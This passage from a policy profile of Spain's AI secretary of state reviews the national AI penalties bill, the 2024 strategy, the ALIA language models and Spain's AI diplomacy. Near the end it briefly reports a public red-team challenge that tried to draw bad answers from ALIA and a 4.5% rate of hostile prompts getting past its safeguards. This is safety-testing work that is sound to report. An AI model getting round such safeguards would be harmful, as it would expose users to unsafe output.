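Article 17 punishes providers that fail to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. It cites paragraphs 1 and 5 of the AI Act's Article 50, but the marking duty is in paragraph 2. The 2025 draft cited the correct paragraph, so the error arose during revision, probably from the item above, which correctly cites paragraph 1. The wording of the article describes the duty accurately, and a court might well overlook the error. Still, Spanish law requires offences to be defined precisely, and a company facing a large fine would surely raise the point.

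A second inconsistency concerns general-purpose models. Article 3 applies the bill to their providers, but the preamble excludes infringements that only the European Commission supervises and gives these models as an example. The conflict has little practical effect, because none of the infringements listed in the bill concerns the special duties of model providers. A company that makes both a model and a chatbot could be fined in Spain over the chatbot, but not for failing to document the model.

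### Deepfakes, minors and digital rights

González Veracruz's views on these subjects are hard to document. Her office produced the draft, but the minister, Óscar López, made the public case for the bill. Both of the ministry's press notes on the legislation quote only him, and she discussed rights and safety in general terms in her March 2026 interview.

The 2025 announcement included a "new digital right" to have an AI system withdrawn from the market after a serious incident, such as a death. The draft's preamble compared it to the right to be forgotten, but it gave individuals little power because the authority decided whether to withdraw a system. The final bill keeps withdrawal as an optional measure and no longer calls it a right.

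In its 2026 note, the ministry also says the bill contains specific measures to protect minors, but none of the bill's 41 articles mentions minors. The bill protects them only by enforcing the AI Act, which bans systems that exploit a person's age to cause significant harm. The ministry gives the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges. The maker of such a toy could face the highest fines.

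The labelling rules do little for a schoolgirl whose classmate makes a fake nude image of her. The AI Act's duties on deployers do not cover personal, non-professional use, and a label would not make the image less harmful.

Two separate Spanish proposals address that harm more directly. A bill on minors online, which the cabinet sent to Congress in March 2025, would make it a crime to spread sexual deepfakes of a person without consent. It would also raise from 14 to 16 the age at which children can consent to the use of their data. A draft law on honour, privacy and image rights, which the cabinet first approved in January 2026, would let people sue over unauthorised AI imitations of their face or voice. The dissolution also ended any bill on these subjects still before parliament.

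Spain had more success in Brussels. After Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced nude images of women and minors, Spain proposed an EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, with French support. The EU agreed to the ban on 7 May 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital. Unlike the labelling duty, the ban applies to the companies that supply these tools.

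The cabinet approved the Spanish bill nineteen days after the EU agreement added two prohibited practices, but the bill's article on prohibitions lists only the original eight. Without an amendment, AESIA would have supervised the two new bans but had no corresponding infringement for which to impose penalties. A replacement bill will have to add both before Spain can fine anyone for violating them, including the ban Spain had requested.

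## The 2024 strategy, the ALIA language models and Spain's case abroad

González Veracruz inherited Spain's current AI strategy. The cabinet approved it on 14 May 2024, when José Luis Escrivá was digital minister, four months before she took the AI post. The plan covered 2024 and 2025, so she had about fifteen months to carry it out.

### Three lines and €1.5 billion

The strategy came with €1.5 billion, on top of €600 million that the government had already mobilised, mostly from Spain's EU-funded recovery plan. Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *The Government approves the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) sets out its three lines:

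1. Building capacity: €90 million for supercomputing, including new AI clusters for MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, €160 million more for scholarships and training, rules for greener data centres, and the ALIA language models.
2. Getting people to use AI: €300 million to buy small firms advice, €350 million to add AI products to an existing subsidy for digital tools, a €400 million fund for companies that develop AI, and GobTechLab, a laboratory that tests AI in central government.
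3. Making AI transparent and ethical, a task the strategy gives mainly to AESIA.

The three sums for companies total €1.05 billion. ALIA gets far more attention but started with only €10.1 million, according to El Periódico de Ceuta.

The Secretariat of State coordinates the strategy, and its head chairs the committee of ministries that monitors progress. González Veracruz has therefore been responsible for the strategy's results since September 2024, although the choices behind it were made before she took office.

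### How she has defended it and carried it out

On 25 June 2025 she opened a hackathon in Madrid on generative AI for biodiversity. According to the ministry's note, *María González Veracruz, Secretary of State for Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said the national strategy, "born in 2021", had put Spain and Europe at the forefront of the digital revolution. The first strategy in fact dates from December 2020. Treating the strategy as continuous is fair to her predecessors' work but makes it hard to tell what she added.

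Her remarks were more about energy and climate than about species. She said people need to learn how much water and electricity AI uses, and that AI must also help solve the climate crisis. Her one concrete step was a technical specification for measuring an AI system's energy use, carbon footprint, water use and performance. More than 20 universities and companies had worked on it, led by her office, and a quality seal was to follow.

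In August 2026 the ministry published its own review of Spanish AI policy, *Atlas de la IA en España*. It lists 19 GobTechLab projects, 374 four-year research contracts worth €120 million, and two of the EU's "AI factories", in Barcelona and Galicia, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers. It also lists more than a million grants to small firms and the self-employed, worth almost €4 billion, but these pay for digital tools of all kinds, not only AI.

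These figures show that the government spent money and started projects, but they are little evidence of the effects, since the review gives no savings or error rates for the 19 projects. The review reports that 21.1% of Spanish companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, but many of them would surely have done so without a strategy.

### How ALIA was built

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), a public research centre, builds ALIA on MareNostrum 5, with help from language-technology centres in the Basque Country, Galicia and Alicante. Under the strategy, the first results were due by the end of summer 2024, but Sánchez presented them on 20 January 2025.

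*Salamandra Technical Report* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies, Llop and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The smallest runs on ordinary hardware, while the largest needs several specialised chips. BSC also publishes the largest as ALIA-40b. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change the models and sell products based on them.

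Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*, the model card for the newest version found, lists 9.83 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text in 35 European languages, plus computer code. Training took about 2.4 × 10^24 computing operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a quarter of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

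The government had promised that Spanish and the co-official languages would make up more than 20% of the training data. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b Model Card* gives these shares for the main corpus:

| Language | Share of training data |
|---|---|
| English | 39.31% |
| Spanish | 16.12% |
| Catalan | 1.97% |
| Galician | 0.31% |
| Basque | 0.24% |

Spain's four languages make up 18.6% of the training, slightly less than promised, and BSC reached that share only by counting their texts twice. The ministry's *Atlas* states that at least 20% of the training was in co-official languages. If that means Catalan, Galician and Basque, the figure is far too high, because together they make up about 2.5%.

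BSC gave the smaller languages more weight in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, by training it on equal amounts of text in each language, about 93 million words apiece. Basque words break into far fewer pieces than they would with a tokenizer trained on the usual mix, so Basque text takes less computation to process. Spanish and English lose very little efficiency. Galician does slightly worse because it had benefited from the large amount of Portuguese in the usual mix.

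The main releases so far are:

- January 2025: the 40-billion base model, which continues a text but has no training in answering questions.
- Later in 2025: a model that classifies text and a translation model based on the 7-billion version.
- December 2025: ALIA 40B Instruido, the first 40-billion version made for conversation, which González Veracruz announced.
- 2026: improved versions of it, numbered 2605 and 2606, probably for May and June.

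### How well it works

Parts of the press criticised the launch. The journalist José A. González (2025), in *The Government Unveils ALIA, Its AI That Warns 'It Is Not Safe'*, pointed to months of delay and to a model that did not recognise the prime minister. Some of this was unfair to a base model. In the model card, BSC warns that the output may be misleading or unsafe and strongly recommends further training before the model is used in a product. But the government had presented it publicly with great ceremony, and a version that people could talk to took another eleven months.

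Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues called the models' performance competitive with open-source models of similar size. Results from outside the team are worse. The *AMALIA Technical Report*, which presents a Portuguese model, compared the 7-billion-parameter Salamandra with other small models on European Portuguese in March 2026. EuroLLM and Apertus are the fairest comparison because both are fully open European models.

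| Model | Exam questions | P3B3, another Portuguese test | Linguistic competence (ALBA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-9B (Google) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 56.8 | 20.0 | 31.0 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 56.1 | 70.5 | 38.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 54.7 | 28.1 | 38.7 |
| Salamandra-7B | 34.1 | 42.7 | 27.4 |

Salamandra had the lowest exam score of the fourteen models compared. It did better on P3B3, where it beat Apertus and Qwen. These numbers are only a rough guide, because ALIA was not built mainly for Portuguese and the 40-billion-parameter model might do much better.

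Catalan is a fairer test of ALIA. *LLM performance on mathematical reasoning in Catalan language*, a study on a Universitat Politècnica de València website, used multiple-choice problems from the Kangaroo school maths competition, and ALIA did worse than every other model. The study describes the Chinese model family DeepSeek as a recent arrival, so it probably dates from early 2025 and used a version of ALIA that had not been trained for conversation.

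BSC's two model cards give ALIA's scores but don't compare them with those of other developers' models. The base model scored about 3 to 7 points higher in English than in Spanish on all five tests that BSC ran in both languages. The gap is unsurprising given how much English is in the data, but it is awkward for a model meant to serve Spanish speakers.

The 2606 version follows instructions reasonably well. An automated judge gave it 69 out of 100 on 270 tasks, and human evaluators gave it 86, though on only 20 tasks. It is weaker at producing structured data, which a public office would need to connect the model to its own software. It scored 62 for JSON and 26 for XML. Hostile prompts got past its safeguards 4.5% of the time. BSC advises against critical uses without extensive testing and says the model cannot work as an autonomous agent.

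González Veracruz described ALIA in stronger terms on 4 March 2026, at the final of a public challenge to improve it. She called it "public, open, safe, egalitarian and without biases", according to the ministry's *Más de 1.000 personas colaboran en el desafío* (2026). In the online round, 974 people made 29,404 attempts to draw bad answers from the model and wrote 1,780 better answers. BSC still warns of possible biases in its model card for the later 2606 version and says a full evaluation of them is under way, so "without biases" is best read as the aim.

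### Is a public model worth the money?

González Veracruz announced the conversational version of ALIA on 17 December 2025 and gave two reasons for ALIA: "strengthening our sovereignty and boosting our talent". *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025), from the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, records her adding that other countries were now following Spain.

The sovereignty argument has some merit. A town council can run ALIA on its own machines, keep residents' data there and ignore any foreign company's change of price or terms. But it could do the same with any model whose weights are free to download, including several that score better. Spain could have trained one of those further on Catalan, Galician and Basque, presumably for less.

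ALIA also uses foreign technology. According to the list in the model card, DeepSeek-V3 wrote, translated or reworked about three quarters of the 714,000 conversations used to train the 2606 version to answer questions. This dependence is mild, because DeepSeek cannot take back text that BSC already has, but a Chinese model still shaped much of how Spain's public AI talks. Amazon's cloud division also helped to run the public challenge.

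The evidence also only partly supports the language argument for a national model. UNED's *ODESIA Year2 Resumen Ejecutivo*, an evaluation by Spain's distance-learning university, found that language models were on average about 20% less effective in Spanish than in English on equivalent tasks, which supports the government's complaint. But it also found that models built for Spanish did no better in Spanish than comparable multilingual ones, so a national model is not an obvious solution.

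Developing talent is probably the better reason for Spain to train its own models. Adapting someone else's model would not have taught a Spanish team to assemble trillions of tokens and train on up to 2,048 chips. BSC has also documented its data sources in more detail than most developers. The initial €10.1 million is cheap by the strategy's standards, although it may not include supercomputer time.

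It is harder to tell who uses ALIA. Six groups showed applications at the December event, in areas such as legal work, emergency management and checking news. The ministry's August 2026 review lists town councils, the Alhambra and the Tax Agency as users, but doesn't report how many people use ALIA there or whether it works better than what they had. The page for the 2606 version showed 1,059 downloads in a month. That doesn't suggest heavy demand, though the count is weak evidence because one download can serve a whole agency.

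### What she has argued abroad

González Veracruz presented the strategy and ALIA in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, at the G20's first ministerial meeting on AI, data governance and innovation. Spain attended as a permanent guest. Speaking to ministers and secretaries of state from 35 countries, she argued for global governance of AI that involves experts, companies and citizens as well as states. She also said that people and businesses will trust AI only if personal data and intellectual property are protected.

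The ministry's *España defiende en el G20 Sudáfrica el fortalecimiento del multilateralismo* (2025) describes commitments that González Veracruz cited at the G20 in South Africa, which Spain had already made at the United Nations. It mentions no agreement that she signed at the G20. Spain and Costa Rica had steered the creation of an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Spain had also given €3 million to a UN laboratory on AI governance in Valencia. Sánchez had offered to host the panel's first meeting, which later took place in Madrid.

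Four weeks later, on 28 October, she spoke in Andorra at a meeting on digital cooperation between Spain and Ibero-America, the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Europe and the Americas. According to the ministry's *María González Veracruz defiende en Andorra* (2025), she called for shared rules and "a united position of Europe together with Ibero-America". She said technological sovereignty makes no sense without "linguistic sovereignty", and presented ALIA as a way for the region to deal with English-language models on equal terms. The ministry's account mentions no signed commitment either.

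ALIA supports that last point only weakly. BSC does not guarantee its performance in Portuguese, the language of Brazil, and warns that text from the web over-represents standard varieties of a language, which could also be a problem for many speakers in Latin America.

Her political argument is stronger. Spain is too small to set terms for the largest AI companies alone. The EU has a law and a large market, and its rules would be harder to ignore if Latin American governments adopted similar ones. But she has not said what the common position would contain or how anyone would enforce it. The two UN bodies can study and discuss AI but cannot bind governments or companies. The ministry's next listed step was an Ibero-American digital forum planned for November 2026.

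It is unclear who represented Spain at the AI summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In her TRUST Lab interview of March 2026, González Veracruz said she had personally defended Spain's position at the UN in New York and the G20 in South Africa. She did not mention either AI summit, but she may still have attended.

### Which risks she talks about

Most of the risks González Veracruz raises concern rights, inclusion and dependence on others. In Cape Town she spoke about personal data and the gap in internet access between Africa and richer regions. In Andorra she spoke about languages that English-based AI might push aside, and in Madrid about water and energy.

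In March 2026, an interviewer asked González Veracruz whether AI could threaten the security of people and companies. "It can", she answered. The danger she described was people misusing AI. She compared AI to the arrival of the internet and called for cybersecurity measures, clear rules and international cooperation against "fraudulent use". She also said Spain, like most of its European partners, had long relied on international providers for key security technology, and pointed to a state-backed centre in Murcia that will design secure chips.

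She does not mention AI systems escaping human control, or a catastrophe on the scale that some AI researchers fear, in any of these statements. Her views on both are unknown. These were mostly short speeches on other subjects, and nobody appears to have asked her directly.

Her minister, Óscar López, has used more urgent language. In Barcelona on 14 May 2026, he called AI governance a "completely civilisational" question and said that the people working on it become more convinced "that we are late" the more they know. He referred to an AI that had found weaknesses in the financial system, and said he did not want engineers to testify one day that the technology had got out of hand, as financial products did before the 2008 crisis. He proposed an alliance of "middle powers" behind a third technological path, according to the ministry's *Óscar López defiende una alianza con las potencias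 medias* (2026).

López worried mainly about power in very few hands, which is close to González Veracruz's concern about dependence. He spoke two months after her interview, so events in between may explain some of the difference in tone.
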